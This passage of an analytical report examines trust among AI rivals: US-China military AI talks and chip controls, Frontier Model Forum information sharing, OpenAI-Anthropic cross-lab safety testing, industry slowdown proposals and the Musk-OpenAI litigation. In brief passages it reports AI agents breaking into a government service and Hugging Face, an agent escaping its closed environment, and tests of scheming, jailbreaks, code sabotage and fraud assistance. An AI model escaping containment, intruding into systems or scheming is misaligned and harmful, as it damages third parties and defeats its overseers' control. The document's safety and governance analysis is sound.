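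The next day, Bessent announced a more specific result, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). He added that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (Faisal's *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (2026)). The first part of his statement covers every military decision and the second only major actions, so it is unclear whether a drone could choose its own target in a small strike. Neither government had explained how the understanding would work by 28 November, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

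It is also unclear whether the round of dialogue promised for November took place. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, the governments had not announced a separate date for it. They may have counted the presidents' conversation as the round, since Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. If they held a separate session of experts, they don't seem to have publicised it.

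### Chips, model theft and rare earths

On 16 November, the US government announced tighter limits on Chinese access to advanced AI chips. Earlier controls had mostly stopped Chinese companies from importing the chips, but the companies could still rent computing time on them in data centres abroad. The new rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026). The rule took effect on 19 November, the day the presidents met in Shenzhen.

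The rule could slow Chinese developers considerably. Moonshot, a leading developer, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

The September summit also followed a hostile act. On 8 September, three American agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models. The firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, had allegedly used adversarial distillation, which means training a model on a competitor's outputs against the competitor's terms of service. The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. Lim and Kok report that China called the accusation "groundless". China also accused the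 United States of suppressing Chinese companies to build a monopoly, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026).

China's most costly countermeasures have been restrictions on mineral exports. On 2 December 2024, about two weeks after the nuclear statement, the Biden administration tightened its chip controls. The next day China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in electronics and weapons. It suspended the ban in November 2025 as part of a trade truce. In 2025 China also restricted exports of rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and many other products. ABC News notes that this was a response to American tariffs rather than chip controls. The two governments had still not settled the dispute when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

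In both 2024 and 2026, the US and Chinese presidents reached an understanding on military AI within weeks of new US chip controls. The talks have continued despite hostile acts but have not prevented them.

### What each act cost

The table compares the main acts by how much each government gave up, whether a government that planned to cheat would have done the same, and how easily the other side can check them.

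| Act | Cost to the sender | Would a government that planned to cheat do it? | Can the other side check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear statement, 2024 | Very little | Yes, because it also wants to control its own weapons | Hardly at all |
| AI dialogue | Officials' time and some criticism at home | Yes, if only to learn about the rival | Only who attends and what they disclose |
| Promise of an incident channel | Very little so far | Yes, because it could stay silent when an incident happened | Whether the channel works, but not whether every incident is reported |
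| "Minimum guardrails" | None while they are undefined | Yes | No |
| Human role in military decisions | Slower weapons, if a government keeps its word | Yes, and it could break the promise in secret | Hardly at all |
| US rule on remote access to chips | Lost business for American firms and a risk to the trade truce | Yes, but so might an honest government | Yes, the rule is public |

The nuclear statement deserves slightly more credit than the table suggests, because China had not joined the earlier Western commitments. But even a very aggressive government has good reason to keep launch decisions away from software that might fail.

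Trump barely committed himself to anything in public, because he left the guardrails undefined and rejected strong regulation on the same day. A dialogue is also easy to abandon. The 2024 talks lapsed for more than two years, and neither government seems to have suffered much as a result.

The chip rule has the clearest cost, but chipmakers and data centre owners bear much of it. Officials might be willing to give up a lot of Nvidia's revenue but much less of something they valued themselves, so an analyst who estimates the government's enmity from the industry's losses could overestimate it.

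The rule is also fairly weak evidence of whether the US can be trusted. It broke no known promise, because the published agreements on AI don't cover chips. A government that would keep to a mutual pause might still restrict its rival's access to chips until a pause was in place.

Copying models is also ambiguous evidence. If the American accusation is correct, the Chinese firms broke the developers' terms of service, and their government may have knowingly allowed it. This is some reason to doubt that China would enforce an AI agreement against its own companies. The copying isn't evidence of high enmity, because a firm that only wanted to improve its products cheaply would do the same.

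### How the incident channel would work

The channel is still mostly a promise. Public statements don't specify who would staff it, which incidents either side must report, or what should happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

Even the scope varies between descriptions. In September, Bessent spoke of incidents that threaten national security. In November, he described warnings about serious incidents involving a government's own models. Xinhua referred only to "AI-related incidents". If criminals in a third country downloaded a Chinese model and used it to attack an American hospital, that would be an AI-related incident, but China might not consider itself responsible for a model that anyone can download.

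Recent accidents show how hard it would be to set a threshold. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics. In July, 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Neither incident seems to have harmed China, but a Chinese official might reasonably want to know that American agents had begun breaking into outside systems.

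Companies will usually learn about such incidents before governments do. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the plan lacks a key element, private-sector involvement. For a warning to reach someone who can act, the company must notice the problem and tell its government, the government must decide to send an alert, and an official on the other side must pass it on. If each of these four steps succeeds 80% of the time, the warning gets through only about 41% of the time.

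The countries' earlier direct lines haven't always worked. In 1999, after American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, American officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts. A government may also refuse to answer because it is angry or hasn't decided what to say, which better equipment wouldn't solve.

### Whether talks are useful without trust

Sceptics argue that the two governments distrust each other too much to achieve anything important. Before the Washington summit, Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed that Trump and Xi sign a one-page document on AI and share the Nobel peace prize. *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* dismisses the idea. After the May summit, the conservative Heritage Foundation predicted in *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) that future meetings would manage tensions without resolving the core conflicts.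 The think tank CSIS thought in *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) that Beijing's new framework for relations was partly meant to buy time and forestall export controls. If so, China would have reason to talk whether or not it planned to keep any agreement.

Chinese sceptics doubt American motives. In a September essay, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for AI companies to slow down for safety and for the United States to keep restricting China's access to chips. The state-run Global Times called this a "Cold War playbook", and the Chinese foreign ministry complained of fearmongering. Both were criticising the essay rather than the official dialogue, but any American safety proposal that leaves China behind could raise the same suspicion.

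Supporters in both countries reply that rivals need a way to talk because they don't trust each other. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the channel only requires the two sides to acknowledge shared vulnerabilities, and can work without strategic trust. He thinks named contacts, categories of incident and emergency procedures would help each side work out early in a crisis what had happened. Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, also sees a growing need for cooperation. On the American side, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need a habit of talking before an emergency. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, draws on Cold War contacts between Washington and Moscow, but warns that without agreed criteria for an alert, one country could still mistake a technical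 fault for an attack.

An example shows when a channel would help. Suppose an AI agent from one country breaks into the other's power grid, and the victim will retaliate if it thinks the chance of a deliberate attack is above 50%. The first government would send a message calling the break-in an accident after 90% of real accidents and, as a cover story, after half of its deliberate attacks. The table gives the victim's estimate of the chance that the break-in was deliberate.

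| Before any message | After the message | If no message comes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.68 |
| 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

The message prevents retaliation when the victim starts at 0.60. It makes no difference at 0.90, because the victim doesn't believe it, or at 0.30, because the victim would have held back anyway. Both camps are therefore partly right, since the channel is useful when there is some distrust but not when distrust is extreme.

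Even then, the channel can be useful if the message includes evidence. If the sender attached technical records that it could fake after only 5% of attacks, the message would lower the estimate from 0.90 to 0.33. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests that cooperation might begin with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. These could help officials learn what convincing records look like before they need them.

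In the last column, a victim that starts at 0.30 retaliates because it expected a message and none came. Without a channel, it would have stayed calm. A government could therefore make a crisis worse by promising alerts that its companies or officials fail to deliver.

### Why a hostile government would still cooperate

The channel's existence does little to raise trust, but using it could do more. If China warned the United States about an embarrassing incident that American agencies hadn't detected, American trust should rise, because an untrustworthy government would be less likely to send such a warning.

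Even a channel that worked perfectly would show very little about enmity. Suppose a government has a 50% chance of winning the race, and the channel makes a shared disaster slightly less likely without affecting who wins. In the race model, the government's average payoff is 1 − e/2 if there is no disaster and 0 if there is one, so it gains from the channel whenever e is below 2. That includes a government that considers its rival's victory as bad as a disaster (e = 1), and even one that considers it somewhat worse, because the channel also protects the government's own chance of winning.

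The chip rule gives only a weak lower bound on enmity. With the figures from the earlier export control example, the rule would be worthwhile for any enmity above about 0.06. On these assumptions, a government that both built the channel and issued the rule could have an enmity anywhere from about 0.06 to 2.

Bessent's proposal to exchange methods for testing models would reveal more, because it might help China compete. Suppose an American system has a 90% chance of being safe, and the exchange would raise the figure for a Chinese system from 70% to 80% but also raise China's chance of winning from 50% to 52%. The United States would then gain from sharing only if its enmity were below about 0.73. Above that level, it would prefer to withhold its methods, even though China's system would be more dangerous as a result.

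## Cooperation among competing AI developers

Bessent's idea of exchanging test methods with China is still a proposal, but the leading American AI developers have shared safety information with each other since 2025. Two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, have also tested each other's models, and in 2026 their chief executives called for the whole industry to slow down. The companies have given up little for this joint work so far, and the largest sacrifices have come from companies that restrained themselves independently.

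### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 to work on the safety of advanced models. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. These six were still the only members in May 2026, so the Forum included neither Elon Musk's SpaceXAI nor any Chinese developer.

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025), a company that wants to join must show that it can build or deploy frontier models at scale, has a record of safety work and intends to contribute. Each member has one representative on the board, and most of these representatives come from policy departments. The Forum's operating revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, which is very little for companies the size of its members.

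Much of the Frontier Model Forum's work is writing guidance. Its *Publications* page lists 18 issue briefs and five technical reports up to July 2026, on subjects such as biosafety thresholds and the security of AI agents. The Forum also manages the AI Safety Fund, which has $12 million for research from the Forum's four founders and several philanthropists. One grantee built a 322-question test of whether a model can help someone solve practical problems in a virus laboratory. Every member can use such a test and none gains an advantage from it, so funding one reveals almost nothing about enmity between them.

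### What members tell each other

In March 2025 all six members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share information about risks. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* explains that the Forum had spent the previous year working with the companies' experts and lawyers on what they could share and what legal protection they needed.

The agreement covers three kinds of information. Members can report vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. They can warn each other about threats, meaning attempts to break into or manipulate models. They can also share what they know about dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make biological weapons or acting without human control.

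The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* lists nine permitted uses for information that companies share, all related to safety and security. A company may use a competitor's jailbreaks to train its own model to resist them, but presumably not to make the model better at writing software.

Because these limits protect members' commercial secrets, members give up less by sharing, which makes sharing weaker evidence of goodwill. Suppose Google finds a jailbreak that works on both its own model and Anthropic's. Google would lose almost nothing by telling Anthropic, and a terrorist attack planned with any company's model would hurt the whole industry, so Google might share the finding even if it badly wanted Anthropic to lose the race.

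Dangerous capabilities are a more sensitive subject because a developer that warns competitors about what its unreleased model can do also tells them how far ahead it is. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, that knowledge can make the competitors more careful or more reckless. The Forum doesn't seem to have published how early its members share such warnings.

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They had also used the agreement to develop guidance on requests about biology and cybersecurity whose purpose could be harmless or dangerous. The Forum planned to try sharing information with frontier developers that aren't members.

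Outsiders can check who belongs to the Forum, what it publishes and who receives its grants, but not what information its members share with each other. The update doesn't give the number of reports or any example of a company fixing a fault because another had warned it. One member might supply nearly all the information while the other five contribute little. Members could also be withholding the most useful information.

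Some secrecy is sensible, because a public list of working jailbreaks would help attackers. But the Forum could safely publish summary figures, such as how many reports members sent, how many members contributed and how long a typical fix took.

The Forum describes information sharing as "heavily trust-dependent" and warns that it loses value if participants fear penalties, lawsuits or competitive harm. The members' continued participation is therefore some evidence that they expect each other to respect the limits, though they may not trust each other with information more valuable than jailbreaks.

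### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In a *cross-lab evaluation*, one developer runs its safety tests on a competitor's models with the competitor's agreement. OpenAI and Anthropic carried out the first major one in the summer of 2025, and both published their results in late August.

OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All six models were already public. OpenAI used Claude's public developer API. Both companies relaxed some safeguards outside the models because those safeguards would have interfered with the tests.

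In one of OpenAI's tests, a model had to keep a password secret from a user who tried to trick it. Both Claude models and o3 got perfect scores. On factual questions, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused less often but gave more false answers. In tests for scheming, o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates of bad behaviour.

OpenAI also tried about 20 variations on each of 60 forbidden requests. The Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini, and were most vulnerable to requests rephrased in the past tense. But OpenAI's staff read through many of the errors and concluded that most of the apparent gap came from mistakes by the automatic grader.

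Anthropic's tests found no serious misalignment in any of the models, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). OpenAI's o3 was the most robust. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, including by giving detailed instructions for making drugs. VentureBeat reported that o3 was better aligned than Claude in these tests, so Anthropic published a result that favored a competitor's model.

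Both companies therefore reported results that favoured a competitor. OpenAI could have left out the grader's mistakes, and Anthropic could have given o3 less credit. Their choice to report these results is better evidence of honest dealing than their decision to run the tests. However, each company knew the other was about to publish a report on its models, so even a company that cared only about its reputation had reason to be fair.

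Each company risked bad publicity and revealed something about how it tests models. In return, each got its models tested in situations its own staff might not have thought of. The risk was fairly small, because any customer could have run many of the same tests on a public model. OpenAI had also released GPT-5 by the time the results came out, and used its report to describe GPT-5's improvements.

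The exercise didn't end their commercial disputes. Soon after the tests, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to Claude over its terms of use.

It is unclear whether the two companies have repeated the exercise. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, describe new failures in frontier models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. Two of these researchers work at Anthropic, but testing a public model doesn't require its developer's agreement, so such work isn't necessarily cooperation. Letting a competitor test a model before release would be riskier for the developer, since the competitor would learn what was coming and might find a fault that delayed the release.

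### Joint action against model copying

In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information through the Forum about adversarial distillation by Chinese developers. The AI Report's *Frontier AI Leaders Unite Against Model Copying by Chinese Competitors* reports that a copied model could reach 80% to 90% of the original's performance with much less computing power. If one company blocks a copier, the copier can move on to another company's model, so each company benefits from knowing which methods the others have detected.

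This cooperation shows very little about enmity among the three American companies, because it helps all of them against a shared competitor. Suppose it lowers the Chinese developers' chance of winning the race by 3 percentage points and raises each American company's chance by 1 point. If every system is equally safe, each company gains because the Chinese developers are less likely to win, and loses a little because its two American competitors are more likely to. It benefits overall unless its enmity towards those competitors is more than 1.5 times its enmity towards the Chinese developers.

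A company could therefore fear all its rivals equally and still join. Joining would also protect its revenue from cheap copies, a benefit the calculation leaves out. At most, the sharing suggests that the three companies don't see each other as much worse than their Chinese competitors.

### Calls to slow down together

Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for a slowdown, on 12 September 2026. Sam Altman of OpenAI backed the call that day despite his long feud with Amodei. Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk also agreed with Amodei.

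Two days later, Altman wrote that OpenAI wouldn't wait for new legislation or an exemption from competition law. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, then revealed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google for several weeks (Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026)).

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a way to measure the pace. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes his proposal for limits based partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely next words. A lower perplexity means better predictions. Developers often use the logarithm of perplexity, which they call loss.

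Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want developers to agree on limits to how far AI can exceed human ability, and to show that they have enough safeguards before passing each one. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. But Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they didn't propose a first limit, name anyone to check compliance or set a penalty for breaking the rules.

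Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed Pachocki's publication of OpenAI's loss figures over time, published Anthropic's in return, and gave three reasons why loss alone would make a poor limit.

Loss measures progress only in pretraining, when a model learns from large amounts of text. It misses progress from reinforcement learning, the later stage when developers reward the model for solving problems or behaving well. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives Kaplan's figures for loss and for Anthropic's internal measure of capability. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on the capability measure. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable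 o3.

Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could change its training in ways that make the loss look worse without weakening the model. His third is that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. He suggests also tracking how capable a model is once all its training is complete, how well it can evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

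Each company has an incentive to prefer a measure that would restrain its competitors first, so Kaplan's objections could be partly strategic. The GPT-4.5 example is a real problem either way.

### Competition law as an obstacle and an excuse

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If companies agree to delay better products for the sake of safety, their customers may still get less for their money.

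On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in California. They allege in *Buist v. Anthropic* that the companies illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products (AP, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). The suit concerns possible harm to paying subscribers, and the plaintiffs want an injunction and triple damages.

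Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that the plaintiffs rely on public statements and press reports and have no leaked emails or secret witnesses. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer, Altman's response as an acceptance and Lehane's remark as confirmation. They also cite Amodei's comment that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating. The plaintiffs don't claim that the safety concerns are fake.

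The suit may fail, since several executives can support the same idea without having agreed on anything. But it makes even talking about a joint slowdown risky. This may be why Pachocki suggested that developers adopt the common limits individually. A company can normally set its own policy, but the plaintiffs count a public proposal followed by matching promises as an agreement.

Legal risk also gives companies an excuse not to slow down. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption from competition law a ruse. This criticism has some merit, because competition law doesn't stop a company from slowing down by itself. But a company that slows down alone can lose ground to those that don't, so it might sincerely want an agreement.

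A law that set the same limits for everyone would avoid much of the difficulty, since the companies wouldn't have to agree among themselves. In a second essay on 30 November, Amodei called for such a law, including a speed limit on using AI to improve AI. A company that only wanted an excuse would have little reason to ask for binding rules, unless it expected Congress to do nothing.

The legal risk makes it harder to tell what a refusal to cooperate means. Suppose a competitor is equally likely to be trustworthy or untrustworthy, and that without the risk, 80% of trustworthy companies and 30% of untrustworthy ones would agree to a joint slowdown. A refusal would then lower the probability that the competitor is trustworthy from 0.50 to 0.22. If fear of lawsuits reduced those shares to 30% and 10%, a refusal would lower the probability only to 0.44, because most companies of both kinds would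 refuse.

### From the cheapest act to the costliest

The table ranks the acts by their net cost to the company, using the questions from costly signaling theory. The order in the middle of the ranking is a matter of judgement.

| Act | Net cost | Would a company that planned to cheat do it? | Can competitors check it? | Can the company undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing information on distillation | Below zero, because it protects the company's own models | Yes | Partly | Yes, by stopping |
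| Proposing shared limits | Almost nothing until someone sets a limit | Yes | There is nothing to check yet | Yes |
| Publicly supporting a slower pace | Some legal risk | Yes | Hardly at all | Yes, with some embarrassment |
| Sharing vulnerabilities through the Forum | Staff time and a little know-how | Yes, and it could withhold the best information | Only what it sends | Yes, by stopping |
| Publishing loss figures | Competitors learn about its progress | Perhaps, and it could alter the figures | With difficulty | No |
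| Cross-lab evaluation | Possible bad publicity | Less likely if it had something to hide | Yes | No, once the results are public |
| Pausing or delaying training | Lost time in the race | Less likely, unless it needed the time anyway | With difficulty | It can resume but can't recover the time |

Slowing model development was the most competitively damaging step, and OpenAI and Anthropic each took it alone. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from its closed environment. The company called the pause "a real competitive cost". Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, although Amodei had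 previously called for 60.

Both companies had reasons of their own to stop. OpenAI needed to find out how its agent had escaped, and Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. An untrustworthy company might also stop if it feared an accident or theft.

Even so, a delay can put an upper bound on enmity. Suppose Anthropic's delay cuts its chance of winning from 30% to 28% and raises the chance that its own system is safe from 85% to 90%, while the chance for its rivals' systems stays at 85%. The delay is then worthwhile if Anthropic's average enmity towards its rivals is below about 0.82. If the delay raises the chance that its system is safe only to 86%, the bound falls to about 0.16. Outsiders don't know which figure is closer to what Anthropic's executives believe, so they can't tell whether the delay reflects low enmity or a large expected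 improvement in safety.

### Public relations or working trust

Critics see much of this as self-promotion. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, argues that Anthropic uses existential risk as marketing and that slowing frontier AI development would protect the company from competition. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for everyone to slow down.

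A general slowdown would tend to preserve the leader's position. That explains Anthropic's support better than OpenAI's, since Karpf describes OpenAI as the company that Anthropic was beating. If everyone slows down, a company that is behind loses some of its chance to catch up. But Altman risked little by endorsing the idea while nobody had set a limit. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, calls the agreement between major developers rare but notes that other forces are still pushing them to accelerate.

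The companies' record is mixed. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's claim that Anthropic has at times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the short term, but says that at other times it doesn't.

Most of the evidence for working trust comes from less visible acts. A company gets little publicity from confidentially warning a competitor about a jailbreak, so if the Forum's exchanges are as useful as it reports, public relations is a poor explanation for them, though self-interest is still a good one. Pachocki's and Kaplan's articles also show one company answering another's disclosure with its own within about two weeks, and trust might start to grow this way.

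But most of these joint steps should build little trust, because an untrustworthy company would have taken them too. A safety researcher at Anthropic may have good reason to believe that her counterpart at OpenAI will keep a vulnerability confidential, but much less reason to believe that OpenAI would stay within a capability limit if secretly breaking it could win the race.

A harder test of cooperation would be for a company to tell its competitors about a dangerous capability before release, then hold back the model while they checked their own models. The company would lose sales and reveal its lead, and a competitor could use the time to catch up. No developer seems to have done this publicly.

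## Feuds and lawsuits among the leaders of AI companies

Some of the people who would have to agree on a joint slowdown dislike each other intensely. Elon Musk asked a court to remove Sam Altman from OpenAI, and Altman has been at odds with Dario Amodei since before Amodei left OpenAI to co-found Anthropic. This hostility matters in a race model only if it affects what the companies do.

### How a leader's dislike could enter the race

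A race model treats each company as a single decision-maker, which is a reasonable simplification when a few executives choose when to release a system. Suppose a company's board has an enmity of 0.4 towards a competitor, but its chief executive loathes the competitor's boss and has an enmity of 0.8. If the two have equal influence, the company acts on an enmity of about 0.6. In the two-team race with public information and μ = 0.5, raising both companies' enmity from 0.4 to 0.6 increases the chance of disaster from 0.59 to 0.72.

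To show that this happens, an analyst would need to find a company that takes bigger risks to beat a disliked competitor than to beat an equally strong one whose leaders it gets on with. Suppose a delay would bring a company safety benefits worth 0.008 on the race model's scale, but would shift 2 percentage points of its chance of winning to a rival. If every system is almost certainly safe, that shift is a loss of 0.02 × e, where e is the company's enmity towards the rival. The company should accept the delay if e is 0.3, because the loss of 0.006 is smaller than the benefit, and refuse it if e is 0.5, because the loss of 0.010 is larger.

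A change of leader would also test whether the hostility is personal. If it is, a company should become less hostile toward a rival once the person it dislikes has left.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk, Altman, Greg Brockman and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit. Musk gave it $38 million over several years. By 2017 the founders thought they needed a for-profit arm to raise enough money. Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) recounts that Musk wanted control of it, the others refused, and he left the board in 2018. He launched a competitor, xAI, in 2023 and sued OpenAI in 2024.

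Musk accused Altman and Brockman of unjustly enriching themselves and of breaching a charitable trust, which means using a charity's assets for something other than its purpose. He accused Microsoft of helping them by investing $13 billion. He asked the court to order OpenAI and Microsoft to pay up to $150 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit, to remove Altman and Brockman, and to undo the for-profit structure.

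The trial in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI began in Oakland, California, on 27 April 2026. On 18 May a nine-member advisory jury took about two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late, because he had known enough about his claims more than three years before filing. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. Neither she nor the jury decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission.

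Musk's lawyers promised to appeal. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the judge suggested this would be difficult because the timing was a question of fact. The current status of the appeal is unclear.

### Two accounts of Musk's motives

Musk told the jury that the case was simple, because "it's not OK to steal a charity". His lawyers pointed to the fortunes created by OpenAI's success. Brockman testified that his stake was worth close to $30 billion, and former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever put his own at about $7 billion. Altman has no direct stake but holds shares in companies that do business with OpenAI, including $1.7 billion in the fusion company Helion (Miami Herald's *Elon Musk loses case against Sam Altman over OpenAI's overhaul*). These holdings gave the three men a financial reason to favour the new structure, but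 they could also have believed that OpenAI needed it.

OpenAI's lawyers described Musk as a jealous rival who left when he couldn't have complete control. One of them, William Savitt, called the lawsuit a hypocritical attempt to "sabotage a competitor". Altman testified that the founders didn't want any one person to control AGI, however good that person's intentions. He said he had once thought very highly of Musk and felt that Musk had "abandoned us" (OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026)).

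The jury saw hundreds of private messages, journal entries and company documents, far more than outsiders usually see. But these records mostly concern a struggle over who would run OpenAI and how it would make money. They are good evidence that the founders fell out, but weak evidence of what risk any of them would now take to stop another from winning.

The timing of the suit doesn't settle Musk's motive either, because events in 2023 would have given new reasons to sue to both a business competitor and a founder with a sincere grievance. Musk started a competing company that year, so it is fair to ask why he didn't sue earlier if he cared only about the mission. But OpenAI also made a $10 billion deal with Microsoft that year, and his lawyers argued that it then gave up its commitments to safety and open-source work.

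### A lawsuit as a payment to harm a rival

Lawsuits cost money, so a plaintiff who sues a rival may be paying to hurt it. Goldman quotes the *Fortune* journalist Jeremy Kahn, who had long assumed that for Musk "the lawsuit itself was the whole point". Even a losing case can distract a competitor's managers, expose their private messages and worry investors. During the trial, OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, so uncertainty about its structure was especially unwelcome.

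In principle, an analyst could work out how much the plaintiff was willing to pay. Suppose, for illustration, that a case costs $30 million and has a 5% chance of success, and that the rival and its backers lose $150 billion if it succeeds. Their expected loss is $7.5 billion, so the plaintiff needs to value each dollar of that loss at only 0.4 cents for the case to be worthwhile.

Commercial gain could explain the same decision. If success would make the plaintiff's own company worth an extra $600 million, the expected gain is $30 million, which covers the cost without any ill will. Sincere grievance could also explain it. A plaintiff who would pay $600 million to restore the charity's original purpose would also have reason to sue, and that may not be a lot for the world's richest person. The three motives can also combine, in which case none would need to be as strong as it would alone.

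The filing doesn't show whether Musk sued out of principle or hostility, and the remedies he requested don't help much. He asked for the money to go to OpenAI's charitable arm rather than to himself, which fits his account of a betrayed mission but also fits a wish to hurt OpenAI's investors. He also asked for Altman and Brockman to be removed, which would satisfy a personal grudge, but a plaintiff who sincerely believed they had misused a charity would want the same thing.

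An observer would learn more from settlement talks. Suppose OpenAI offered to restore the nonprofit's original powers on terms that left the company strong enough to keep competing with xAI. This offer should tempt a plaintiff who mainly cared about the mission, while one who mainly wanted to weaken a competitor should refuse it.

Even a reliable estimate of ill will would not be enough to estimate enmity. Valuing each dollar a rival loses at 0.4 cents amounts to a profit weight of −0.004. For a firm that would lose no more in a disaster than by losing the race, this raises enmity only from 1 to 1.004. The calculation gives a minimum, so the plaintiff's real ill will could be far greater. But a lawsuit doesn't show how the plaintiff would compare a disaster with losing the race, and that comparison has a much larger effect on enmity.

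### The xAI suits

Musk's company xAI has also sued OpenAI. In one case, it accused OpenAI of getting a former xAI engineer, Xuechen Li, to take trade secrets. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case on 15 June 2026 because xAI hadn't shown that OpenAI induced him to do so (The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI*, 2026). She didn't let xAI revise its complaint a second time (Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*).

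The competition claims were still open in May. In his original lawsuit, Musk accused OpenAI and Microsoft of creating a monopoly and OpenAI of urging its investors not to fund rivals. Judge Gonzalez Rogers had set these claims aside for later. She doubted that they were good claims, because the industry has "lots of competition". xAI was pursuing a separate antitrust case.

Losing repeatedly doesn't prove that a plaintiff sued out of spite. Companies often sue over departing engineers, and a firm that fears losing its secrets has reason to sue no matter who runs the competitor. Several suits against the same company are better evidence of a feud than one, but xAI also has more to gain from weakening OpenAI than from weakening most of its other competitors.

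### Altman and Amodei in documents

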